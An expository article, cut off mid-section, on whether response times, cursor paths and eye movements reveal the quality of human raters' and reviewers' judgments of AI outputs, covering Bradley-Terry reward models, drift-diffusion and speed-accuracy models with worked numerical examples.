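# Response Times and Process Traces as Evidence about the Quality of Human Oversight Judgments

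## What are response times and process traces, and why use them to judge human oversight?

AI developers rely on people to judge what their systems produce. Raters compare, score and label outputs, and developers train the next model on the results. A rater who approves or vetoes outputs or actions in live use is called a reviewer. Each label, ranking, score, approval or veto is an oversight judgment, and developers usually keep only the judgment. A process trace is a record of how the person reached that judgment, such as their cursor path, scrolling, keystrokes or eye movements. The simplest trace is the response time, measured from when an item appears on the screen to when the rater answers, including time spent reading.

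Suppose two raters see the same question to a chatbot and the same two answers, A and B. One picks A after 4 seconds and the other picks A after 90. Both judgments enter the training data as one text marked "chosen" and one marked "rejected". A common training library expects these two columns and none for time, according to PyTorch's *torchtune.datasets.hh rlhf helpful dataset*. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, point out that standard preference datasets do not yet log response times, although logging them costs almost nothing. A considered choice and a guess therefore get the same label, a concern that Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) raise in *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*.

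### From judgments to a reward model

The most common oversight judgment in training is the pairwise preference, a choice between two answers to the same prompt. Many interfaces also ask how much better the chosen answer is. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work. According to the textbook, developers still reduced these ratings to a binary signal before training.

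The training itself goes through a reward model, a model that learns to score answers the way raters would and then supplies the scores for training another model. Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model. Give each answer a hidden strength $p > 0$, and let the probability that a rater prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ be $i$'s share of the total, $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$, where the score $r$ can be any number, turns this into

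$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i-r_j).$$

Only the gap between the scores matters. If the gap is 0, raters are equally likely to pick either answer. They pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time if the gap is 1, and about 95% of the time if it is 3. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ averaged over all pairs.

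The 4-second rater and the 90-second rater contribute the same term to that average. The gap in the formula measures preference strength, but a single choice shows only the preference's direction, so the model has to infer the strength from the pattern of choices across many pairs. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. These choices don't show which preference is stronger. Strength matters when a system must choose between a risky action that usually turns out well and a safe but mediocre one. Echenique and colleagues note that the drift-diffusion model, psychology's standard account of choices and their timing, reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula if one ignores the timing.

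Other oversight judgments include harm labels and approvals. For a harm label, a rater marks a prompt or an answer as harmful or scores it, for example from 0 to 100. For an approval, a reviewer allows or stops an AI agent's proposed action, and the decision takes effect at once. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests. This rate alone doesn't show whether users check the requests, since most of the commands are presumably safe.

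### Four meanings of "quality"

Calling a judgment good can mean that it is correct, that the rater would give it again, that the rater put effort into it, or that the rater gave it sincerely. Judgments often have some of these qualities but not others, so a trace that tracks one quality may be useless for assessing the rest.

A judgment can be correct only where there is a fact to get right, such as whether a piece of code runs. In preference data, the chosen answer is often just the better of two, and both may be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeler may reward a confident tone even when the answer is false. A rater can make this mistake every time, even when working slowly and carefully.

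Consistency means giving the same judgment to the same item again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same side in 68.0% of 75 cases. The "slightly better" choices were so unstable that the researchers kept only the "much better" ones for testing models. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a rater who had scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a chatbot's stock greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They doubt there was any preference to measure. Even a perfectly consistent rater can measure the wrong thing. For example, one rater may read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive", and each may still give the same judgments every time.

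Effort is the reading and thinking that goes into a judgment. It tends to improve the judgment, though a tired expert may still judge better than a diligent novice. A rater is honest if the label reports what they think. Someone who reads every word and then marks a product down because a rival firm made it is dishonest, even though they made an effort and may well be consistent.

### What the usual checks miss

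Developers already check raters with gold items, which have known right answers and are mixed in with the rest. *Beyond Labels* (2026), which set out to model how long crowd workers take to pick and rank words, excluded every participant who missed even one gold item. Those items were designed to have unambiguous answers. They therefore show whether a rater copes with clear cases, but oversight is mostly needed for unclear ones. Gold items can't exist for matters of opinion. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), for example, more than 3,000 raters in five countries were told to follow their own opinion and had no outside rubric. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, raters who pass attention checks also continue to contradict themselves.

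Inter-rater agreement compares different raters on the same item. Because raters who guess will sometimes agree, researchers usually correct for chance with a statistic such as kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

Correcting for chance makes agreement between labelers look much weaker. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives agreement rates of 76% for the labelers OpenAI selected for GPT-3 and 63% for Anthropic's. With two options and chance at 50%, a rate of 63% corresponds to a kappa of only 0.26. Yet low agreement need not mean bad work. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports real splits between raters, excluding ties and slight preferences, on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, two large preference datasets. Some of those splits surely reflect differences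 of taste or values.

High agreement can mislead too. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative or neutral. Overall kappa was 0.76, "excellent" by convention, but it fell from 0.92 to 0.60 over successive batches. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. The researchers attribute the difference to a shared frame of mind. But the students' labelling times were further apart in the later batches, so fatigue could account for part of the gap. And because the students labelled 901 tweets within a minute of one another, they may have been sitting together and conferring, which would raise agreement without improving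 their judgments.

The remaining check is to ask raters how sure they are. *dopanim* (2024), a dataset of look-alike animals with each annotator's times and stated confidence, includes annotators whose confidence is very unreliable. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' image comparisons, participants reported high confidence on 28 of 60 trials on average and said they were unsure on about 10. One person reported high confidence on 59 of the 60, and such nearly identical answers carry almost no information.

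### Recording the process

A response time needs two timestamps, one when the item appears and one when the rater answers. Many annotation tools save only the second. Abdulmumin and colleagues had to use the gap between one submission and the next, which includes any pause between items. Even with both timestamps, a response time includes any interruptions. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports an average of 419 seconds for a simple choice between two long answers, after removing outliers to limit the effect of breaks and distractions. MultiPref is one of the few preference datasets with recorded times, and Kaufmann and colleagues found only a weak signal in them.

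A script in the web page can log cursor movements, scrolling and keystrokes on the rater's own computer. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) also blurred all the text except what lay under the cursor, so that the cursor's path recorded what raters read. They collected 1,000 preference pairs this way, with three raters per pair. The blurring makes people read in an unusual way, and of the 20 people in the pilot survey who commented on the mouse tracking, seven complained, mainly that it slowed them down.

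Recording eye movements requires a camera. A webcam is cheap, but its frame rate and calibration are generally too poor to follow the small eye movements of reading. A dedicated eye tracker is more accurate, but the rater has to come to a laboratory to use it. Papadopoulos and colleagues used one that recorded gaze 250 times a second, calibrated it for each of 30 participants, and got an average error of 0.76 degrees, or about 8 millimetres on the screen at their viewing distance of 60 centimetres. That is easily accurate enough to tell which of two pictures someone is looking at, but rather coarse for single words.

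### Why a fast or slow answer is ambiguous

The rater who answered in 4 seconds cannot have read everything. The pairs that de Langis and colleagues used had about 270 words in the two answers together, and their raters spent roughly a third of a second on each word. At that pace, the answers alone take about 90 seconds to read, and 4 seconds is enough for a dozen words. A dozen words would still be plenty if answer B opened in the wrong language. The fast rater may have been certain, practised enough to spot the flaw at a glance, or not trying at all. The 90-second rater may have been careful or confused, or may have read for ten seconds and then stepped away.

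Studies of paid labelling bear out the muddle:

- In *Integrating Crowdsourcing and Active Learning for Classification of Work-Life Events from Tweets* (2020), workers who spent under 90 seconds on a task produced significantly worse labels, but beyond that point extra time made no difference.
- *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) reports lower accuracy among workers who were unusually fast and also among those who were unusually slow, with a pattern that changed from task to task.
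- In *Much Ado About Time* (2016), a study of video labelling, time spent had a correlation of 0.227 with the share of true labels a worker found, and of 0.036 with the share of the worker's labels that were right.
- Abdulmumin and colleagues found no relation between speed and agreement. Their students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady, and agreement fell most steeply after their pace had levelled off.

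With preferences, slower reading can even go with less agreement rather than more. In the study by de Langis and colleagues, raters who disagreed with each other had read slightly more slowly than raters who agreed, at 338 milliseconds a word against 315. Their slower reading seems to reflect the difficulty of the pair more than the quality of the rater.

Response times are hard to interpret partly because of the speed-accuracy trade-off. With the same skill, a person can answer sooner and make more mistakes, or take longer and make fewer, because the extra time lets them take in more information. In *QuALITY* (2021), for example, annotators who had only 45 seconds with a long article to answer a multiple-choice question about it got 48.2% right, where guessing would give 25%. Their accuracy under the same time limit improved with practice, probably because they learned how to search the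 text. A response time therefore reflects both a rater's ability and how cautious the rater chooses to be, and raters paid per item have a reason to choose speed.

### What it takes to validate a measure

A measure is valid when evidence supports the interpretation someone gives it. The claim that a rater did not try therefore needs much more evidence than the claim that the rater took 4 seconds.

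Using response times as evidence about the quality of a judgment requires an independent measure of that quality. For approvals, a planted error can provide one. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with its coding agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it published this while promoting an automatic replacement for such prompts, but the design is sound because the right answer was known. The published figures don't include how long each tester looked at the prompt, so they cannot show whether the quick approvals were the bad ones.

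Predictions from a trace must also be more accurate than a trivial guess. Using response time alone, Papadopoulos and colleagues correctly predicted whether a rater would report high confidence on 58.1% of trials, compared with 55.0% for always guessing "not high". They tested their predictions on people whose data had not been used to fit them, which matters because a rule can otherwise succeed by learning the habits of particular raters. Differences in response time can also come from text length or reading speed, so Kaufmann and colleagues compare times only within groups of similar judgments, such as those by a single rater.

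Finally, a measure that separates raters reliably may still do harm when used to filter them. Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters in a dataset of harm scores by how often they contradicted themselves. The more consistent half scored content as more harmful, by an average of 13 points out of 100, and dropping the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The inconsistent raters may have been careless, in which case the stricter labels are closer to the truth, or the filter may have removed people with a more lenient view. The researchers leave open whether a reward model trained on the filtered labels would be better.

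## What does a response time reveal about confidence?

Psychologists use the drift-diffusion model to distinguish quick answers that reflect certainty from quick answers that reflect a lack of caution. The model treats a choice as a noisy tug-of-war between two options. *The Drift Diffusion Model* (Krajbich, 2026) traces it to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1945 published an efficient procedure for deciding between two hypotheses as data come in. Psychologists later applied the idea to human choices, and it became a standard tool in the form Roger Ratcliff gave it in his 1978 theory of memory retrieval.

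### How the model works

Take a rater who has to choose between answers A and B. The model splits the response time into stages:

1. The rater takes in the two options without yet weighing them. This stage, plus the time it takes to press a button at the end, is the non-decision time.
2. The rater gathers evidence and keeps a running total, which starts at 0. Evidence for A pushes the total up and evidence for B pushes it down. On average it changes by $v$ per unit of time, which is the drift, but noise jolts it in both directions along the way.
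3. The rater picks A as soon as the total reaches $+a$, or B as soon as it reaches $-a$. The number $a$ is the boundary.

The total evidence after time $t$ is $E_t = vt + B_t$, where $B_t$ is Brownian motion, a random path whose position at time $t$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance $t$. The units of evidence are arbitrary, so researchers usually fix the amount of noise and measure drift and boundary relative to it.

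A large drift means the evidence clearly favours one option. In preference tasks, researchers usually set the drift equal to the difference in how much the person values the two options. In tasks with a right answer, it reflects both how easy the item is and how able the person is, as Krajbich notes. The boundary represents caution, and raising it makes answers slower and more consistent.

Two formulas follow, which *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) sets out:

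$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}}, \qquad \text{mean decision time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av).$$

Here $\tanh(x) = (e^x-e^{-x})/(e^x+e^{-x})$, which runs from $-1$ to $1$. At $v=0$ the mean decision time is $a^2$. The time formula follows from the choice formula. When the rater stops, the total is either $+a$ or $-a$, so its average is $aP - a(1-P) = a(2P-1)$, which equals $a\tanh(av)$. The total changes by $v$ per unit of time on average, so the mean decision time is $a\tanh(av)/v$.

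The choice formula on its own is the Bradley-Terry model with a score gap of $r_A - r_B = 2av$, so choices alone determine only the product of the drift $v$ and the boundary $a$. If one group of raters is twice as cautious as another, meaning its boundary is twice as high, its choices imply score gaps twice as large, even if its preferences are no stronger.

### A worked example

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each judge a long run of similar pairs in which one answer is better.

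| Rater | Drift $v$ | Boundary $a$ | Picks the better answer | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.88 | 59% | 0.77 |
| Chloe | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |

Ana and Ben take about the same time, yet Ana is usually right and Ben is not far from guessing. Ben finds the pairs much harder to tell apart. If he were as cautious as Ana, he would need 0.99 time units, but a slightly lower boundary brings his average down to about hers. We therefore can't tell from time alone whether a rater found an item easy or settled for less evidence. Choices alone are not enough either, because a more cautious rater can be as accurate as one who finds the items easier. Chloe is right as often as Ana, but only because she is twice as cautious, and she takes four times as long.

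Choices and times together do separate the three. Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the drift-diffusion model*, give formulas for working backwards from the data. With a constant boundary, they reduce to

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{(2P-1)\,\ln\frac{P}{1-P}}{2T}}, \qquad a = \frac{1}{2v}\ln\frac{P}{1-P},$$

where $P$ is the share of choices that went to the more popular option and $T$ is the mean decision time. Entering Ben's 58.7% and 0.767 gives back a drift of 0.2 and a boundary of 0.88.

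Both inputs are averages over many choices, so a single judgment and its response time don't determine either parameter. One 4-second answer therefore remains ambiguous even if the model is exactly right.

Response times add the most information when choices are nearly unanimous. With a boundary of 1, a rater picks the better answer 98.2% of the time at a drift of 2 and 99.8% at a drift of 3, and it would take hundreds of choices to tell those rates apart. The mean decision times, 0.48 and 0.33, are much easier to distinguish. In the simulations in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, response times added little when preferences were weak.

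The example assumes that the total starts at 0, but a rater may lean one way before seeing the item. Researchers represent this lean by moving the starting point, as Krajbich describes. A reviewer who approves nearly everything might start halfway to the "approve" boundary, at $+0.5$ with boundaries at $\pm1$. If an item gives no evidence either way, this reviewer still approves it 75% of the time. Those approvals take 0.58 time units on average, while refusals take 1.25. The fast approvals then reflect only the reviewer's habit.

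### When slow answers are worse, and when they are better

In the basic model, when a person judges the same pair repeatedly, their slow answers are as likely to be right as their quick ones. Ana picks the better answer in 88% of both her quick and her slow responses. She always stops at a total of $+1$ or $-1$, and her odds of being right depend on the size of that total and on the drift, not on how long she took to reach it.

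In real data, however, errors are typically slower than correct answers, and for a while this counted against the model. According to Krajbich, Ratcliff solved the problem in 1978 by letting the drift vary from trial to trial. Suppose half the pairs are easy, with a drift of 2, and half are hard, with a drift of 0.2, and the boundary is 1 throughout. Of the answers given at 0.25 time units, 69% concern easy pairs and 86% are correct. At 2 time units, those figures fall to 7% and 62%. The slow answers are less accurate here because most of them come from hard pairs, not because taking longer caused errors.

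A falling boundary has the same effect even when the pair never changes. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, proved that accuracy on a fixed pair rises, falls or stays level over time exactly as the boundary does. If $b(t)$ is the boundary at time $t$ and the noise is 1, the chance that an answer given at that moment is right is

$$P(\text{right} \mid t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2v\,b(t)}}.$$

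With a drift of 1, a boundary that falls from 1 to 0.5 lowers accuracy from 88% to 73%.

Lowering the boundary over time makes sense when a rater doesn't know how far apart the answers are. Suppose a rater has thought for a long time and the total is still near 0. If the rater knew that one answer was much better, but not which, the lack of progress would have to be bad luck, and it would make sense to carry on. Without that knowledge, the rater should conclude that the answers are probably about equally good and that further thought isn't worth the time. Fudenberg and colleagues showed that in this case the best boundary eventually shrinks towards zero.

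They then fitted the model to the choices of 39 hungry people who had rated 70 foods and afterwards chose between pairs of them. A falling boundary fitted significantly better than a constant one for all but three people. Only 12 people's average response times differed statistically significantly between correct choices, where they picked the food they had rated higher, and incorrect ones, and all 12 were faster when correct. The other 27 may have made too few incorrect choices for a difference to show.

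Slower answers can also be more accurate. If a deadline forces Ana to pick whichever answer is ahead, a later deadline gives her more evidence. She would be right 69% of the time after 0.25 time units, 84% after 1 and 98% after 4. An earlier version of Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki's work, *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015), cites experiments in which slower answers were less accurate under normal conditions but more accurate when people had an incentive to be fast. Raters paid per item have that incentive.

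The relation between speed and accuracy can also reverse when we compare different people instead of one person's answers. The 2018 paper cites studies of reasoning puzzles in which people who answered faster were less likely to be right. The model can explain this if impatient people set lower boundaries. The slowest raters may thus be the most accurate, even if each rater's slowest answers are that rater's worst. A rule that trusts fast answers could therefore identify a rater's better answers but still rank the raters wrongly.

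### From decision time to confidence

Confidence is a rater's own estimate of the chance of being right. The basic model has no obvious way to represent it, since the total is the same size at the moment of every choice. One way to add it is to use elapsed time, because a total that reaches 1 quickly suggests a stronger drift than one that reaches it slowly.

In the learning model of Fudenberg and colleagues, consider a rater who expects drifts to be normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If the rater's accumulated evidence totals $E$ after time $t$, the justified confidence that the leading option is better is $\Phi(|E|/\sqrt{1+t})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A total of 1 justifies 81% confidence after 0.25 time units but only 67% after 4. How far confidence should drop depends on what the rater expects. Someone who believed that every pair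 was equally hard would have no reason to feel less sure after a slow choice.

In Pleskac and Busemeyer's two-stage theory of choice and confidence (2010), evidence keeps accumulating for a short while after the choice, and the rater's reported confidence depends on the resulting total. After a wrong choice, the later evidence tends to favour the other option, so people are less confident in their errors on average and sometimes notice them. On this account, confidence depends partly on what happens after the answer, so two raters can have the same response time even if one regrets the choice at once and the other stays sure.

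Other factors also affect response time, which makes it an even less reliable sign of confidence. For the image raters that Papadopoulos and colleagues studied, response time predicted high confidence barely better than a constant guess.

### Does time track preference strength?

The evidence is better for preference strength than for stated confidence. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, analysed four datasets of choices about gambles, delayed payments and sharing money with a stranger. From each person's choices they estimated a single number, such as how heavily the person weighs losses against gains, and used it to calculate how close each decision was to indifference, where both options are equally attractive. In all four datasets, people were slowest near indifference.

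In one experiment, a single response time gave some information about how averse people were to losses. The 61 participants first decided whether to take a coin flip that would win them $12 or lose them $7.50. Among the 44 who declined, those who did so faster tended to be more averse to losses across all 30 of their decisions. The rank correlation was 0.43, which is useful for one response time but leaves most of the ranking unexplained. The correlation was similar among the 17 who accepted, at 0.41, but with so few people it could be chance.

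Slow choices were also less stable. When people faced the same decision about delayed payments twice, the choices they later reversed had taken a median of 1.36 seconds the first time, compared with 1.17 seconds for the choices they repeated. For gambles, the figures were 2.36 and 1.4 seconds. The relationship held after the researchers controlled for how close the options were in estimated value.

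Long response times were more informative than short ones, because very long times occurred almost only near indifference, while short times occurred at every level of preference strength. Konovalov and Krajbich estimated each person's preferences by taking their slowest 10% of decisions and averaging the values at which the person would have been indifferent between the options. This crude method ignores what people chose, yet its estimates correlated between 0.44 and 0.71 with those from choices. It did better than a drift-diffusion model fitted to the times with the same settings for everyone. In ordinary labelling work, however, the slowest answers are also the most likely to include a break.

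In a further test, Clithero (2018), cited by Konovalov and Krajbich, used the drift-diffusion model to improve predictions of food choices that were not in the data he had fitted it to.

Times can also correct a mistake that choices alone invite. Suppose 70 of 100 raters find answer X better by 1 point, and the other 30 find answer Y better by 4. X wins the vote, but Y is ahead by half a point on average. Choices can't expose this without an assumption about how preferences are distributed. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, a working paper that the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2021, replace that assumption with a condition on response times. Let $p$ be the share of choices that go to X, with $p>\tfrac12$, and let $F_X(t)$ and $F_Y(t)$ be the shares of X choices and Y choices made by time $t$. If

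$$F_Y(t) \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,F_X(t) \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0,$$

then X is worth at least as much as Y on average. Multiplying both sides by $1-p$ gives a plainer reading: at every moment, the choices of X so far must be at least as numerous as the choices of Y so far. In the example, the 30 raters with strong preferences answer first, Y takes an early lead, and the condition fails. Failure doesn't prove that Y is better. It only means that the majority for X isn't enough to settle the matter.

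The result assumes that stronger preferences produce faster answers, but it does not require an exact formula for how much faster. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also show that data from a standard drift-diffusion model always meet the condition for the option that is actually preferred. Random noise in response times need not invalidate the inference if it is unrelated to preference. This requirement can fail when raters are pooled, because if the people who favour Y also read slowly, their strong preferences will look weak.

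According to the same paper, if the noise in people's valuations is symmetric, preference strength should be compared across pairs using a specific percentile of response times rather than the mean or median. For an option that people choose with probability $p$, it is the $(1-p)/p$ percentile of the response times for that choice. If people choose the option 80% of the time, this is the time by which the fastest quarter of those choices have been made. If they choose it 60% of the time, it is the time by which two thirds have been made.

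Economists have since built on these ideas. *Measuring utility with diffusion models* (Berlinghieri, Krajbich and colleagues) proposes a way to estimate boundaries, drifts and the values people place on options directly from experimental data. *Who Likes It More?* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) uses survey response times to compare groups' preferences and to flag cases where a standard analysis may mislead.

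### Does the model fit judgments of long AI answers?

Most of this evidence comes from quick decisions. *Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff, Smith and colleagues, 2016) describes diffusion models as accounts of "speeded decision making", and the decisions that Konovalov and Krajbich studied took 1 to 3 seconds on average. Comparing two long chatbot answers takes far longer, and people spend much of that time reading.

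Reading is a problem because it takes so long. At the pace de Langis and colleagues recorded, 30 extra words add about 10 seconds. In the experiments on repeated choices, response times for decisions that people later reversed and those they repeated differed by at most about one second. If preference strength has a similarly small effect on how long raters of AI output take, a small difference in text length will obscure it.

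Subtracting reading time as part of non-decision time would help if reading time were constant. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* assumes that non-decision time is constant for each person, which is reasonable for pictures of snacks but hard to defend for texts of different lengths. Fudenberg and colleagues suspect that if non-decision time varies at random, nobody can recover its distribution from the data without restricting the shape of the decision boundary.

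Reading and deciding also overlap. A rater usually reads answer A first and starts forming a view of it before seeing B. A factual error in the last line of B may then outweigh all the earlier evidence. The basic model describes this poorly because it assumes a steady drift, although researchers have developed versions in which the drift changes with attention.

The drift-diffusion model may also apply to long decisions. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) reports findings on chess moves that are consistent with a version of the model in which players are unsure how good each move is. In that version, strong signals lead to earlier and better decisions. This may not hold for comparing two essays, because a reader can't take them in all at once as a chess player can the board.

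The drift diffusion model also does not fit all quick decisions. Hellmann and Pachur (2026), in *When does the drift diffusion model fail in risky choice?*, collected 14 public datasets with 1,388 participants and 199,157 choices between gambles. They used a standard theory of risky choice to set the drift and checked whether the model could reproduce the response times. The link between stronger preferences and faster answers varied considerably across datasets. The model fit rather poorly when people accepted or rejected a single gamble or chose between simple ones, but satisfactorily when both gambles had several possible prizes.

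This is a problem for applying the model to approvals, since a reviewer who allows or blocks an agent's command is making an accept-or-reject decision. It is somewhat more encouraging for comparisons of two complex options. Hellmann and Pachur also found that adding response times to the analysis changed the estimated preferences little, even where the model described the times badly, so plausible preference estimates are not evidence that the model predicts timing correctly. The broad pattern of slower answers near indifference can hold even where the model's detailed predictions fail, since Konovalov and Krajbich found it with simple gambles too.

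The formulas above don't apply to ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, such as harm scores, because the model covers choices between two options. Krajbich notes that its extension to several options is less well understood. For ratings, researchers have proposed models in which evidence moves in two dimensions towards an arc, and the point where it reaches the arc determines the rating.

A developer could in principle test whether the model fits before relying on it, using a procedure that Fudenberg and colleagues proposed in 2020. The procedure uses the whole distribution of decision times, because a model with two adjustable parameters can always match the average choice and the average time. It estimates how the share of choices for each option changes with decision time, calculates the drift and boundary those shares imply, simulates decision times from them, and compares the simulated times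 with the real ones. If the two distributions differ by too much, the model is wrong for that data.

They tried the test only on artificial data, with 1,000 choices per run. It raised false alarms in about 5% of runs, as designed, when the data came from a drift-diffusion model and the test assumed a constant boundary. False alarms rose to 11% when the test allowed the boundary to bend twice and compared the times in finer detail. The more flexible version was also worse at catching wrong models. On data from a quite different random process, the constant-boundary version rejected the model every time, but the version with two bends did so only 28% of the time in one set of runs.

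The test also assumes 1,000 independent choices between the same two options with the same drift and boundary. De Langis and colleagues collected only three judgments per pair. Asking 1,000 people to judge one pair wouldn't solve the problem, because they would differ in taste and caution. Echenique and colleagues allow for differences in taste when they use response times to estimate average preferences, but their main method still assumes that all raters have the same boundary.

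## How can a rater's skill be told apart from the rater's speed?

In educational testing, as in timing raters, a response time reflects both how long the item takes and how fast the person works. Testers usually handle this with the hierarchical model that van der Linden (2007) proposed for computer-based exams in *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items*. As De Boeck and Jeon (2019) point out in *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests*, the model measures people without describing the mental process behind an answer. It therefore doesn't require separating reading from deciding, which was the main obstacle to using the drift-diffusion model on long texts.

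### One equation for accuracy and another for time

The accuracy equation gives each person an ability $\theta$ and each item a difficulty $b$. In a common version,

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}},$$

where $a$ is how sharply the item separates strong people from weak ones. Apart from $a$, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with a person and an item in place of two answers. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of being right. If people can also succeed by guessing, with probability $g$, the chance becomes $g + (1-g)P$, or 75% in this case if there are two options.

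*Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling* (van der Linden, 2009) bases its time equation on the ordinary definition of speed as work divided by time. Suppose one person adds 375 and 229 in 9 seconds, and another adds 375, 229, 58 and 79 in 13 seconds. The second person took longer but may well have worked faster, because the longer sum requires more work. That sum is hardly more difficult, so an item's time demand has to be a separate quantity from its difficulty.

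Time equals work divided by speed, and taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. With random variation added, the equation is

$$\ln T = \beta - \tau + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0,\sigma^2),$$

where $\beta$ is the item's time demand, $\tau$ is the person's speed and $\sigma$ is the spread of log times on that item. Logarithms suit response times because the times can't fall below zero but sometimes run very long.

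The two equations share no parameters, so a skilled but slow rater gets a high $\theta$ and a low $\tau$. A second level of the model connects the equations by letting ability and speed correlate across people, and difficulty and time demand correlate across items. Some versions of the drift-diffusion model can't represent a skilled but slow rater. *Characterizing the Manifest Probability Distributions of Three Latent Trait Models* (Marsman, Sigurdardóttir and colleagues, 2019) analyses a version in which the boundary depends only on the item and the person contributes only an ability, so equally able people have the same expected times.

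### A worked example

Suppose an item typically takes 60 seconds and log times on it have a standard deviation of 0.5. To judge whether a particular time $t$ is unusual, we compare it with the time the model predicts for that person on that item. Bolsinova and Molenaar (2018), in *Modeling Nonlinear Conditional Dependence Between Response Time and Accuracy*, use this standardised residual:

$$z = \frac{\ln t - (\beta - \tau)}{\sigma}.$$

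| Rater | Typical time on this item | $z$ for 28 seconds | $z$ for 6 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 60 seconds | −1.5 | −4.6 |
| Twice as fast | 30 seconds | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| Twice as slow | 120 seconds | −2.9 | −6.0 |

An answer after 28 seconds is normal for the fast rater, but for the slow rater it is 2.9 standard deviations faster than usual, which suggests that something was different about this judgment. An answer after 6 seconds is suspicious even from the fast rater.

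A suspiciously fast judgment isn't necessarily careless. If the model is right, roughly 180 in 100,000 judgments will have response times at least 2.9 standard deviations shorter than predicted just by chance.

The calculation also treats the item's time demand and the rater's speed as known, but in practice both are estimated. With this spread, 25 items with known time demands would be enough to estimate a rater's speed to within about 10%. An estimate of an item's demand from only three raters, the number de Langis and colleagues had for each pair, would typically be off by around 30% even if we knew the raters' speeds exactly. Text length would probably help to predict the demand. De Boeck and Jeon report that some researchers have added item features to the hierarchical model for this purpose, although such applications are rare.

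### Are fast raters better or worse?

Ability and speed have no fixed relation across tests. Van der Linden lists correlations between them of 0.30 on an American accountancy exam, 0.25 on a test of Dutch as a foreign language and 0.04 on an arithmetic test for military recruits. The correlation was −0.25 on the quantitative part of a business-school admission test and −0.65 on the Natural World Assessment Test, so more able people tended to work more slowly on those two. His explanation is that able people manage their time better, speeding up when the limit is tight and slowing down when they have time to spare.

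Even with the larger correlations, speed is a weak guide to an individual rater's ability. If the correlation is 0.30, knowing a rater's exact speed reduces our uncertainty about their ability, measured as a standard deviation, by only 5%, and if it is −0.65, by 24%. A developer would also have to find out whether the correlation is positive or negative for the task at hand.

Correlating raw times with raw scores is worse, because the items can create a relationship between the two. In an earlier report with the same title as the 2007 paper, van der Linden (2005) describes an adaptive test, which gives harder questions to people who are doing well. Ability and speed were uncorrelated, but more able people spent substantially more time because they got harder questions, which took longer. A developer who sends the most difficult outputs to the best raters will make those raters look slow for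 the same reason.

His later paper has a starker example. It takes two students picked arbitrarily from a large dataset, with nothing in common except the 15 questions they answered. Their times on those questions correlated at 0.89, and each student's right answers correlated with the other student's times, at 0.27 and 0.21.

Because of the speed-accuracy trade-off, the model's $\theta$ measures a person's ability only at the pace they chose. Van der Linden notes that test scores rank people by ability only if they all work at the same speed. A rater who does well in an unhurried qualification test may therefore do worse once the job pays per item and they work faster.

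### What happens when people change pace?

The model assumes that each person works at a constant speed. It also assumes conditional independence, which means that once a person's ability and speed are known, their time on an item does not help predict whether they got it right. The slow rater's 28-second answer would then be no more likely to be wrong than one that took 120 seconds, and the residual would be useless for judging the quality of single answers. A developer can use residuals for that purpose only if conditional independence fails in a predictable direction.

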